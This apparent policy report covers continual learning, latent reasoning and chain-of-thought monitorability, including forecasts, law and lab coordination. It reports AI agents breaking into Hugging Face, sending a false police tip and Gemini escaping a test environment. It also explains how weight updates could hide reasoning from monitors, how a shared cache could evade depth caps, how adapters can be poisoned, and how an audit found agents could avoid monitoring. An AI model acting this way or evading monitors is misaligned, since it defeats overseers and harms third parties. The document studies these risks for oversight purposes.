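Cursor's tests before each release can catch sudden failures but may miss gradual ones. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of 1,000 harmful test requests, and each update lowers the true rate by 0.2 percentage points. Chance moves the measured rate by about 0.7 points, so comparing each version with the previous one would rarely detect the drop. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the model would refuse only 75 percent. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline within about three days.

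The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a rule of this kind: a model that drifts too far from its tested state would have to be evaluated again. It also suggests that developers log what the model learned from each update. But a model that learns from everything it encounters may also learn from frequent tests, and get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

Nobody could test every set of personal weights this way, because giving 1,000 test requests to each of 100 million models would take 100 billion answers per round. A provider could instead test a sample, or limit how much an adapter can change. LINEUP's eight numbers are easier to test, because a developer could try extreme values of each and get a fair idea of the worst the system could do. Sui and colleagues don't discuss this advantage.

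Shared and personal updates also carry different risks from *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants data that trains a model to behave harmfully. In a shared model, a successful attack reaches every user. Large batches dilute any one account's influence on common behaviour, but they dilute an attack on a rare phrase much less, because hardly anyone else's data contains it. A poisoned personal adapter affects only its user, whose assistant might pick up the poison from a malicious web page. The poison could stay there for a long time, since no one else would see the symptoms. In a text memory, the same attack leaves a note that someone can find and delete.

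Privacy favours personal weights more clearly. A shared model costs the least to serve, but if it is trained on one firm's code, it might reproduce some of that code for a competitor. An adapter stores what was learned from that code in a file that only the firm uses. Training on scores carries less of this risk than training on users' own text, but the scored answers may still repeat confidential code.

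### What the law requires when a model changes

Existing laws are mostly written for finished products, though some allow for later changes. For high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count, even if the system keeps learning in use. For general-purpose models, European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat further training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. A new version every five hours would therefore not count as a new model, though the provider would have to keep its documentation up to date. A customer that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and training an adapter would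 use far less.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer that ships hundreds of small updates would have to decide when they add up to a substantial modification.

The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that learning in use could undermine this approach. Laws such as these single out powerful models partly by the compute used to train them, which becomes a poor guide to a model's abilities if it gains new ones after training. An audit before release would be little help in assessing a model that later picked up dangerous knowledge in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

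His example for liability is an insurance tool. One company builds a general model that does not discriminate by race, a second adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent causes the change but doesn't intend it and cannot detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns. If the developer were liable, it would have a strong reason to limit live learning, while customers would have a reason not to buy the tool if liability fell on the agent.

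The argument applies mainly to personal weights. When all customers share a model that is updated often, as with Cursor, the developer still chooses the data, sets the rewards and approves each release, so the party with the expertise also has control. Responsibility is therefore much clearer than when each customer reshapes their own model.

The other legal pressure is deletion, because the EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A company can comply by deleting a note or an adapter. It is not settled when merged weights count as personal data, and European regulators said in December 2024 that this depends on the individual model. A cautious developer could avoid the question by training only on data from users who have agreed to it, or by removing personal details before training.

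### Are learned weights a kind of neuralese?

Weight updates might also make readable reasoning less useful for safety. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argued that continual learning resembles neuralese because both carry information forward in a form nobody can read. A model could write out its thoughts in every conversation and still be influenced by earlier thinking that was stored only in its weights.

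The post's author replied that unreadable knowledge, which every model already has from pretraining, is less worrying than unreadable reasoning. If working out how to get around a safety measure takes more steps than fit in one forward pass, the model still has to write them down, wherever it learned the relevant facts. The author allowed one exception, where the model comes across a complete plan written by someone else.

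The reader replied that hidden thinking is limited because it stops when the answer ends. Weight updates could remove that limit by letting each session build on the hidden results of earlier ones.

Online weight updates could in principle hide reasoning from a monitor. Suppose a model writes a thousand words to reach a conclusion, and training on that text lets it reach the same conclusion immediately the next time. It can then start a longer argument from that conclusion, and a monitor that reads only the new argument won't see the steps behind it. But unlike in latent reasoning, the model wrote out those steps at some point. If the developer keeps the training data and has a monitor read it, most of the reasoning remains available, though scattered over many sessions.

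The author's reply has two weaknesses. It depends on dangerous reasoning being too long to do without writing, but GPT-6 Astra can already do work without writing that would take a person roughly half an hour. It also covers only behaviour that a model must reason its way to. Reinforcement learning can teach a model tricks like those Jackson and colleagues found in Composer without the model ever writing out a plan, so reading its chain of thought may not reveal them.

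Updates between conversations therefore seem less dangerous than neuralese, as long as the developer logs its training data, tests for changes in behaviour and reads the reasoning. Updates *during* a task are much closer to neuralese, because they can carry unreadable results from one step to the next and may leave no training log.

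## Published forecasts and developers' predictions, and how they have fared

In 2025, the typical forecast put the first leading model with latent reasoning in the middle of 2027. As most forecasters expected, no such model became publicly known before the end of 2025. The September 2026 report about GPT-6 Astra made the typical forecast about nine months too late under some definitions, but didn't affect it under others. The best-known predictions about weight updates are harder to grade because they don't include probabilities or specify whether a "solution" to continual learning has to change a model's weights.

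### Forecasts that have come due

Most of the numerical forecasts come from Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that other users write and settle. A price of 13 percent means that traders collectively treat the event as 13 percent likely. The *Brier score* measures how far a probability p was from the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

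A perfect forecast scores 0. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1.

The most heavily traded of these markets, *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason*, stood at 18 percent in February 2025 and 13 percent in October. No such model had come to light by the deadline in January 2026, so the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.18² = 0.032 and 0.13² = 0.017.

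The comments under the market show some of the evidence traders had. One bet on "yes" after hearing a podcast with Jack Rae, who was leading Google DeepMind's work on reasoning in Gemini. The trader paraphrased Rae as saying that he didn't want to make latent reasoning taboo, liked the abilities it could bring and thought better models would probably make interpretability easier. Rae had an obvious interest in a technique that could improve his own product. Another trader had replicated Coconut, the best-known version of hidden-state feedback, and found that it saved tokens but cost far more to train, which was a better guide to what happened in 2025 than Rae's views.

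Traders were much less sure about open models. The market *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* stood at 48 percent in December 2024, the month the Coconut paper appeared, and had fallen to 29 percent by July 2025. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites a market on the opposite side of the question, by the researcher Leo Gao, which in late 2025 gave transformers a 91 percent chance of still being the best language models by 2026.

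In October 2025, traders in the market *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* put the chance of this happening by January 2026 at 14 percent. In December, they cut that to 5 percent and put the chance of it happening by July 2026 at 22 percent.

| Forecast | Date of price | Probability | Apparent outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model reasons in latent space by January 2026 | February 2025 | 18% | No | 0.032 |
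| The same | October 2025 | 13% | No | 0.017 |
| At least one leading model uses neuralese by January 2026 | October 2025 | 14% | No | 0.020 |
| The same | December 2025 | 5% | No | 0.003 |
| The same, by July 2026 | December 2025 | 22% | No | 0.048 |
| Top open models reason opaquely in 2025 | December 2024 | 48% | No | 0.230 |
| The same | July 2025 | 29% | No | 0.084 |
| Transformers still lead by 2026 | Late 2025 | 91% | Yes | 0.008 |

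Each outcome is based on the market's rules and what was publicly known at the deadline, not on Manifold's official settlement. A company could have been using latent reasoning without disclosing it. The July 2026 outcome is the least certain because that market also counts models that a company uses internally for real work. It would change to "yes" if Astra qualifies and OpenAI was already relying on it before July.

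These good scores are weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would have scored a perfect zero on every row. The 5 percent price was also from less than a month before the deadline. A move to looped transformers would not have changed the answer to Gao's question, because a looped transformer is still a transformer.

### What Astra does to the forecasts for January 2027

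Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space*, a follow-up to the 2026 market, stood at 39 percent for January 2027, 57 percent for January 2028 and 65 percent for January 2029 when prices were last recorded in April 2026. In November 2025 a trader asked the market's creator whether Huginn's repeated block would count, and the creator thought it would.

Astra should therefore settle the question as "yes" for all three dates, if the creator accepts the evidence and judges Astra to have been the best model at some point. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka considers it highly likely that the model loops and says it is probably the best he has used. But he points out that Pachocki's statement about depth would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, which would leave the answer at "no". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model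 could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture, which could settle whether Astra loops.

The market on the first date gave January 2027 a 28 percent chance in October 2025 and 38 percent in December. It requires that an activation can loop an arbitrary number of times, so whether Astra counts depends on whether OpenAI can adjust its loop count. Manifold's *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?* uses almost the same definition but lists Huginn's architecture as an example that would count. Since The Information compared Astra to Huginn, a judge who followed that example would probably count Astra. In July 2025 this market gave a 33 percent chance that some but not all leading models would qualify on 31 December 2026 and a 41 percent chance that all of them would, for a total of 74 percent that at least one would.

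| Forecast for January 2027 | Date of price | Probability | Score if Astra counts | Score if no model counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model reasons in latent space | April 2026 | 39% | 0.372 | 0.152 |
| At least one leading model uses neuralese | October 2025 | 28% | 0.518 | 0.078 |
| The same | December 2025 | 38% | 0.384 | 0.144 |
| At least one leading model reasons without tokens (31 December 2026) | July 2025 | 74% | 0.068 | 0.548 |

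If Astra counts, the first three prices did worse than a 50% forecast, and the market with one trader and 15 units of play money clearly did best. If Astra doesn't count, that market did worst. One event isn't enough to distinguish a well-informed forecaster from a lucky one, and this ranking also depends on how a judge interprets one phrase.

The same model gets a different result under Fabien Roger's Manifold question, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, because a few loops per token fall far below his limit of 100,000 heavy operations without readable text. Roger compares that limit to what a human brain could do in 1 minute 40 seconds if each neuron took a millisecond to fire. The market's price was 56 percent in May 2025 and had fallen to 47 percent by December.

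*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns that a cap on loops per token might no longer limit the hidden depth of a whole answer if the cache is shared across loops. If Astra has such a cache, it could fail Roger's test.

Nobody can score Roger's market yet. It concerns the first AI system that lets developers do in 10 days what would have taken them 300 with the AI of 2020, and Roger will decide when that has happened. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* expressed slightly more confidence that developers would stay with text than the 47 percent price implied, but gave no number.

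A market based on a prediction by the blogger Scott Alexander has the loosest definition. In February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 70 percent chance that a leading model with millions of users would think in neuralese by the end of 2030. Astra probably doesn't qualify, because testers could still follow most of what it wrote. A future model whose written reasoning was gibberish could qualify without any latent reasoning, so this probability is a poor guide to model architecture.

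Forecasting a date avoids having to pick one deadline. On Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), 13 forecasters gave a median date of 19 June 2027. They put a 25 percent chance on a release before 18 September 2026, and a 10 percent chance on none before 2030. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, 15 days before that lower quartile. If Astra counts, the event came earlier than these forecasters thought likely, but not shockingly so, since well-calibrated forecasters should see about one event in four happen that early.

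### Prices with very few people behind them

Some of these markets contradict each other. In December 2025, *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* gave a 55 percent chance that all leading models would use neuralese by January 2028, while a companion market gave a 54 percent chance that at least one would. For July 2028, the figures were 59 and 57 percent. The first figure in each pair can't correctly be higher than the second, because all leading models can't use neuralese unless at least one does. In a busy market, someone would have made easy money by correcting the error, but these two markets had only two and seven traders.

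The July 2025 price of 74 percent for at least one leading model is just as hard to reconcile with the price of 28 percent three months later. No news explains a drop that large. It seems more likely that one person made a small bet and nobody else noticed.

The market on the best model by 2026 deserves more weight because it had 30 traders by October 2025 and far more money at stake. Roger's market had ten traders, so its fall from 56 to 47 percent might reflect one or two people changing their minds. Even so, the thin markets and the Metaculus forecasters roughly agreed in the second half of 2025 that the first case would come around mid-2027. Their forecasts may not have been independent, because all of them had probably read the same scenario.

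The market on all leading models looks likely to score fairly well despite giving a poor answer. It put the chance for January 2027 at 34 percent, and no second frontier developer has confirmed that it uses loops. If none does by the deadline, the forecast will have a Brier score of 0.34² = 0.116, where 0 is perfect.

### AI 2027 and the pace of events

That scenario was AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, the models of a fictional company, OpenBrain, begin to reason in neuralese in March 2027. Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that, in the version of the story that ends badly, the AIs then stop reasoning in English and send each other neuralese vectors instead of messages.

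Astra's loops fall far short of this. The model still writes out most of its longer reasoning, and nothing public suggests that copies of it exchange activations. The prediction is therefore still open, with about four months left. If a few loops were enough to fulfill it, it would have come true six months earlier than the scenario predicted.

The AI 2027 scenario gives a date for every event, including some its authors thought could easily come later. They considered this path more likely than any other single one, but their median dates for the most dramatic events were several years later. In early 2026 they graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent.

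Applying these rates to the neuralese forecast gives rough revised dates. The original date, March 2027, is 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, 23 months becomes about 35 (23 / 0.65), which moves the date to March 2028. At 70 to 90 percent, it becomes 26 to 33 months, which puts the date between late spring and the end of 2027.

This calculation deserves little weight, though. The 65 percent figure averages measures that grow fairly smoothly, such as computing power, revenue and benchmark scores, whereas adopting neuralese is a single decision by one company. Astra arrived after 17 months, so a first step towards latent reasoning came early, although the rest of the scenario ran late.

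AI 2027 also makes two predictions about weights. For late 2025, it expected companies to keep replacing their models with versions trained on more data. Its authors judged this to be on track, citing a guess by outsiders that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all continue the same base model. But those were periodic releases, and the weights stayed fixed between them. For January 2027, it predicts a model called Agent-2 that never stops training and gets new weights every day. Cursor already updates its coding model that often. Outsiders can't check whether a leading developer does the same with an internal model.

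A comment in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes Kokotajlo as putting "maybe like 8%/yr" on a breakthrough such as neuralese or online learning. Over five years that compounds to 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34 percent, far below the 87 percent that the first-date market gave for neuralese by 2030. But Kokotajlo meant a breakthrough that would produce superhuman coders within a year or two, so both estimates could be right if latent reasoning is likely to arrive but unlikely to change much. Astra fits that combination fairly well so far.

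After the news about Astra, Kokotajlo warned that even if OpenAI went no further with such architectures, "others might". Kahn found several safety experts who shared this worry. Kokotajlo runs a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, and its influence depends partly on people taking such warnings seriously. His warning gives no date, so it can't be proved wrong, but a confirmed case at another developer would support it.

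*My AI Predictions for 2027* makes the clearest forecast on the other side, that language models will still be using a text chain of thought, "not neuralese", at the end of that year. This has held so far, since Astra's loops supplement its written reasoning. The same list predicts broad agreement by then that language models have reached a plateau. That forecast looks much weaker, because Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

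### What would count as solving continual learning?

Most predictions about continual learning come from interviews and blog posts. Transformer collected the main ones in early 2026, and none of them included a probability.

| Who | Prediction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster (June 2025) | Nobody will solve it in the next few years | Holding so far |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (August 2025) | It is "not as difficult as it seems" | No date, so nothing to score |
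| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | A satisfying solution in 2026 | No confirmed case at a leading developer, with under four weeks left |
| Andrej Karpathy, founding member of OpenAI | Three to five big papers away | No date |
| Nathan Lambert, Allen Institute for AI | Scaling current systems will give an equivalent "for free" | Text memory gives it some support |

Amodei and Douglas work for Anthropic, which sells models and raises money on the expectation that its models will keep improving, so they have a reason to sound optimistic. They also see experiments that outsiders don't. Amodei said that Anthropic had "some evidence" for his view, which led some people to wonder whether it had made a discovery. Sixteen months later, the models that Anthropic sells through its API still have fixed weights. That counts slightly against a big secret advance, though a company could have one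 and consider it too expensive or too risky to ship.

Pessimists can also have an interest in what they predict. Ilya Sutskever, who agreed with Patel that the missing ability is a major obstacle, runs Safe Superintelligence, a research company that would benefit if its larger rivals' methods fell short. Patel doesn't sell models. The most believable remark may be Ali Behrouz's doubt that his own paper, *Nested Learning*, would be enough, because he had an interest in saying the opposite.

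Whether Douglas's prediction comes true depends almost entirely on what "satisfying" means. If an assistant only has to carry lessons from one job to the next, saved notes made that possible before 2026 began, and the prediction was close to trivial. If the lessons have to enter the weights of a model that many people use, Cursor has done it, though with rewards that its engineers design and repair. Bing Liu, the textbook author, has a much stricter standard, which no known product meets. He told Transformer that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting older memories.

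Neither Amodei's remark nor Douglas's, as Transformer quotes them, mentions weights, so the strictest reading of Douglas's prediction may not be what he meant. If he did mean frequent or live weight updates at a leading developer, the prediction is failing on the public evidence. That failure would score 0.64 at an assumed confidence of 80 percent and 0.36 at 60 percent, so the score depends heavily on the confidence assumed.

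Lambert's prediction could come true without weight updates. He called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that attracts researchers even though ordinary scaling would make solving it unnecessary. The comparisons of text memory with weight updates partly support him, since notes beat weight updates on most tasks in the most careful test. But frontier models still often fail to reuse what they have written down, so current systems haven't given users the equivalent of a colleague who learns on the job.

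More specifically, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that techniques like those in Titans and *Nested Learning* will reach frontier models "in the not too distant future". It also reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, mentioned that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans. Titans is Google's own research, so Dean had some reason to promote it, and his reported remark did not commit Google to using it. No Gemini model is known to use Titans.

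The post was more accurate about *where* weight updates would appear. It predicted they would come first in services that can compute an update offline and share it among many users, because separate weights for each user would break up the batches that make serving cheap. Cursor's training of Composer fits this description closely. The post also described a scenario in which firms pay for a private model that keeps learning from their code, documents and internal messages. That hasn't visibly happened, and firms that pay for trained weights mostly buy occasional training jobs.

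### From paper to frontier model

Another way to forecast adoption is to measure how long earlier techniques took to get from a research paper into a leading product. The Huginn paper appeared in February 2025, 19 months before The Information's September 2026 report about Astra. The table compares this interval with three other techniques that reached a leading product and one that hasn't. Epoch AI dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024.

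| Technique | Early paper | First frontier product | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped layers | February 2025 (Huginn) | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 19 |
| Written chain of thought | January 2022 | September 2024 (o1-preview) | 32 |
| Looking up documents before answering | May 2020 | February 2023 (Microsoft's Bing chat) | 33 |
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | February 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 85 |
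| Memory weights that update during use | December 2024 (Titans) | None confirmed | 24 so far |

The length of the wait depends heavily on the choice of starting paper. Raschka traces looped transformers to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which makes the wait about eight years. For mixture of experts, the wait falls from 85 months to 37 when counted from the Switch Transformer, a 2021 paper that applied the idea to very large transformers. Huginn is a reasonable starting point for looped transformers because The Information compared Astra to it, but OpenAI may have been working on the idea long before Huginn, and nobody outside the company knows whether the paper influenced it.

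The finishing dates are also uncertain. OpenAI must have settled on Astra's design well before September 2026, so it decided less than 19 months after Huginn. If a small open model counts, the finishing date is July 2026, with Nanbeige4.2-3B, 17 months after Huginn. For mixture of experts, the date is when Google announced the design, but a rival may have used it earlier without saying so.

Four completed cases support only a very wide forecast. If the next technique to succeed is no different in kind from these four, its wait is equally likely to fall in any of five gaps: below the shortest wait, above the longest, or in one of the three between neighbouring waits. Those three gaps cover 19 to 85 months, so the chance that the next wait falls in that range is 3/5, or 60 percent. For Titans and Coconut, which appeared in the same month, the range runs from July 2026 to January 2032.

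Even that assumes somebody eventually adopts the technique. The completed cases are all successes, and most research papers never reach a frontier model, so the table can't show how likely Titans or Coconut is to reach one. But the other three successful techniques all took more than two years, so the absence of Titans and Coconut from leading products after 24 months is very weak evidence that developers have rejected them.

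## Proposals to keep reasoning in natural language, and whether they would hold

Most proposals for keeping models' reasoning readable call for measurement or disclosure. Few would rule out a particular design, and none sets a numerical limit on how much readability a developer may lose. The table lists whom each proposal would bind and how anyone would detect a breach.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | How a breach would come to light |
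|---|---|---|
| Weigh monitorability in design decisions (joint paper, July 2025) | Nobody | The developer reports it |
| Prefer designs that need written reasoning (industry norms, January 2026) | Nobody | Mostly through the developer's own disclosures |
| Disclose opaque serial depth (September 2026) | Companies that volunteer | Outside evaluators interview staff, who can also report violations |
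| Shared pledge to avoid neuralese | Labs that sign | Undecided |
| Open raw reasoning and architecture to outside auditors (November 2026) | Companies that volunteer | Auditors repeat the developer's tests |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | The developer files a report with the EU's AI Office |

### From requests to outside checks

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several outside groups asked developers to protect readable reasoning. They wanted developers to build good tests of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards, and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The researchers wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit any company to these steps.

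Its advice on new architectures is mild. Developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and should document the decision if they deploy the model. OpenAI partly followed this advice with GPT-6 Astra. The system card covers monitorability at length but leaves the loops out of its account of training. The advice to document would not apply to a company that used such a model only internally.

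The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) goes slightly further. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The "all else equal" condition leaves the advice with little force, because a developer would only consider switching if the new design were better or cheaper. The Forum does want developers to count the harm to monitoring as a "significant con" of latent reasoning.

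Nine days after the first report about Astra's loops, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes, since a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it. Outside evaluators could check the reports without seeing the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them.

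Redwood Research points out that a company can calculate depth before it trains a model, but can only test monitorability on a finished one. But depth doesn't account for garbled text or for some of the ways agents can pass activations to each other. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or store memories in activations, and to let outside experts review tests of monitorability about every six months. In the toughest of these tests, the company would fine-tune a model to carry out a hidden task without revealing it in its reasoning. Companies would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability.

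Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a broader set of disclosures. They want developers to let outsiders see raw reasoning and architectural details, and to report how legible the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's computation, how often monitors catch harmful behaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitors. They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that all three fully disclosed only the last of these. The companies also use different tests, so nobody can properly compare their results.

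Architecture is the hardest thing to get companies to share. Davies and Bearman scored disclosure of architecture two out of five for realism, and access to raw reasoning four. Some developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Google DeepMind has said it may share them when an evaluator has a specific need. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share relevant information about architecture but worries about leaks.

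Auditors with enough access can find problems that a company's own reports leave out. In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, based on three weeks of testing by two outside researchers. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra. Readable reasoning is of little use unless it is monitored, so auditors have to check the monitoring as well as the model.

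### What a legal duty could add

According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to report what the 2025 paper requested to the AI Office, which supervises these models. This gives the regulator information that companies might not publish. But signing is voluntary, and a developer could file accurate reports while its models became steadily harder to monitor.

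In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They are concerned about accountability and cite a series of incidents in 2026. Among these, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini escaped from a testing environment and hacked several companies.

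The Hugging Face case supports their argument. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate it, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Without readable reasoning, investigators could still work out what the agents did, but would find it much harder to work out why.

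A law requiring companies to keep their models monitorable would be hard to enforce, because there is no standard test for monitorability. Lawmakers could more easily require companies to keep their agents' reasoning logs for a set period. They could also require any developer that moves away from written reasoning to demonstrate that its model is no harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have suggested a similar idea. The law would not need to define neuralese, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a convincing demonstration.

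### A limit without a number

OpenAI has made the most specific promise so far. In Astra's system card, it wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not define the limit.

Without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise. Astra was harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor through its reasoning but easier to monitor through its actions, so it might fail a limit based on reasoning and pass one based on actions. The promise also doesn't specify who decides that a model has crossed the limit, whether internal models count, or how good a new demonstration of alignment would have to be. It covers only "further" degradation, so it doesn't cover the decline that Astra had already brought.

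OpenAI seems to care about monitorability but hasn't shown that it would hold back a leading model to preserve it. In December 2025, its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) called on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability for as long as possible, and said that developers might have to give up some performance to do so. Nine months later the company released Astra, knowing it was harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. However, OpenAI published the unflattering results itself, and its researchers say it limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

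Some of its staff wanted a firmer commitment. In September 2026, Jasmine Wang called for a "multilab commitment" to avoid neuralese. Tomek Korbak wrote that it would be one of the darkest days of the current AI era if a leading lab trained a large recurrent model, or one that was otherwise impossible to monitor. He hoped labs would agree never to do it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Korbak, Wang and another safety researcher, Mikita Balesni. All three had signed the 2025 paper before joining the company, and Korbak and Balesni were the paper's lead authors. Korbak had been trying to find out why Astra had so much control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's study of the causes of declining monitorability, published in November, listed him as a co-author who had done the work while at the company.

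According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

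The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to control how employees share its secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in, but it can also use such rules to get rid of critics. Either way, the case exposes a weakness in any scheme that relies on employees, who will probably say less if they aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator. Redwood's proposal is one such scheme, because it lets companies keep their architectures secret on the grounds that staff can tell the evaluators if a report is false. A disclosure agreement should therefore specify which facts employees may share and protect them when they do.

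### Why developers might switch even if both would regret it

Delaney, Guest and Araujo write in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers might all be better off if they all kept readable reasoning, but each might give it up for fear of falling behind competitors. How hard this is to prevent depends on the *monitorability tax*, the overall cost to a developer of staying monitorable.

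Suppose, for example, that developers A and B each choose between written reasoning and neuralese. A developer that switches to neuralese gains 1 unit by avoiding the tax. A developer that switches alone also takes 3 units of business from its rival. But each switch makes a serious accident more likely, which lowers both developers' payoffs by 2 units. The numbers are invented, and the table gives A's payoff first.

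| | B keeps text | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps text** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **A switches** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B keeps text, A gains 2 by switching. If B switches, A loses 3 by switching too and 5 by keeping text. A therefore does better by switching whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up at −3, although they would each have had 0 if both had kept text.

More generally, let t be the saving from switching, e the business taken from the rival, and h the harm to each developer from each switch. Each developer gains by switching when t + e > h, but if both switch, both are worse off when t < 2h. If developers expected an accident to cost them more than they could gain by switching, they would keep reasoning in text without any agreement. Making them liable for damage to other people would have this effect by raising h.

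Verification alone doesn't change the best choice in a single round, since A would switch even if it knew exactly what B was doing. Verification helps if a breach has consequences. With a penalty of 5 units, switching is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 40 percent, because the expected penalty is then more than the 2 units gained.

The rival can also impose the penalty by switching in response. Suppose that each release is worth 70 percent as much as the one before, and that both developers use neuralese once B discovers the breach. If A can hide its switch for two releases, it gains 3.4 units and then loses 4.9, so cheating leaves it worse off. If it can hide the switch for three, it gains about 4.4 and loses only 3.4, so B must discover the breach quickly for the penalty to deter A. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within six months in 2026,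 so a review every six months might be too slow. Redwood Research also suggests an extra review whenever a new design greatly increases depth, which would help if the company reported the change promptly.

Verification also protects developers that haven't cheated. If one developer wrongly believes that another has switched to latent reasoning, the agreement can collapse even though nobody broke it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race set off by "confused reporting" about Astra. Researchers argued about Astra on social media, but a trusted audit would have settled the question within days.

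A shared limit on depth may hold better than a complete ban. In published experiments, most of the benefit of looping comes from the second loop. A cap at about twice the usual depth would let developers keep that benefit, so they would have less to gain by breaking it. If the remaining saving fell to 0.5 and the business at stake to 1, a developer that switched to full neuralese would gain 1.5 units and lose 2, so each developer would stay within the cap out of self-interest. The cap would have to apply to a whole answer, though, or developers could use a shared cache to get around it.

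Nobody knows how large the real tax is. OpenAI's December 2025 study used the same term more narrowly. It found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one and was much easier to monitor, but needed more computing power. This doesn't measure what a developer loses by rejecting latent reasoning. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, whose author worked on Delaney and colleagues' report, lists measuring this loss among the most useful things that technical researchers could do. The tax looks small for loops, since ordinary layers do nearly as well. It could be large for full neuralese, but no one has shown that yet.

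An agreement gets harder to maintain as the number of developers grows. The Chinese companies behind several looped models would be outside any deal among American labs. But outsiders can inspect models with open weights, so a breach in one of those would be easier to spot than one inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Is readable reasoning worth defending?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks it would be a serious mistake for the industry to coordinate around readable reasoning. In September 2026 he wrote that its fragility had always made it "an unacceptable backstop" for safety in the long run. He considered the effort to protect it worthwhile, but expected strategies that depend on it to fail eventually.

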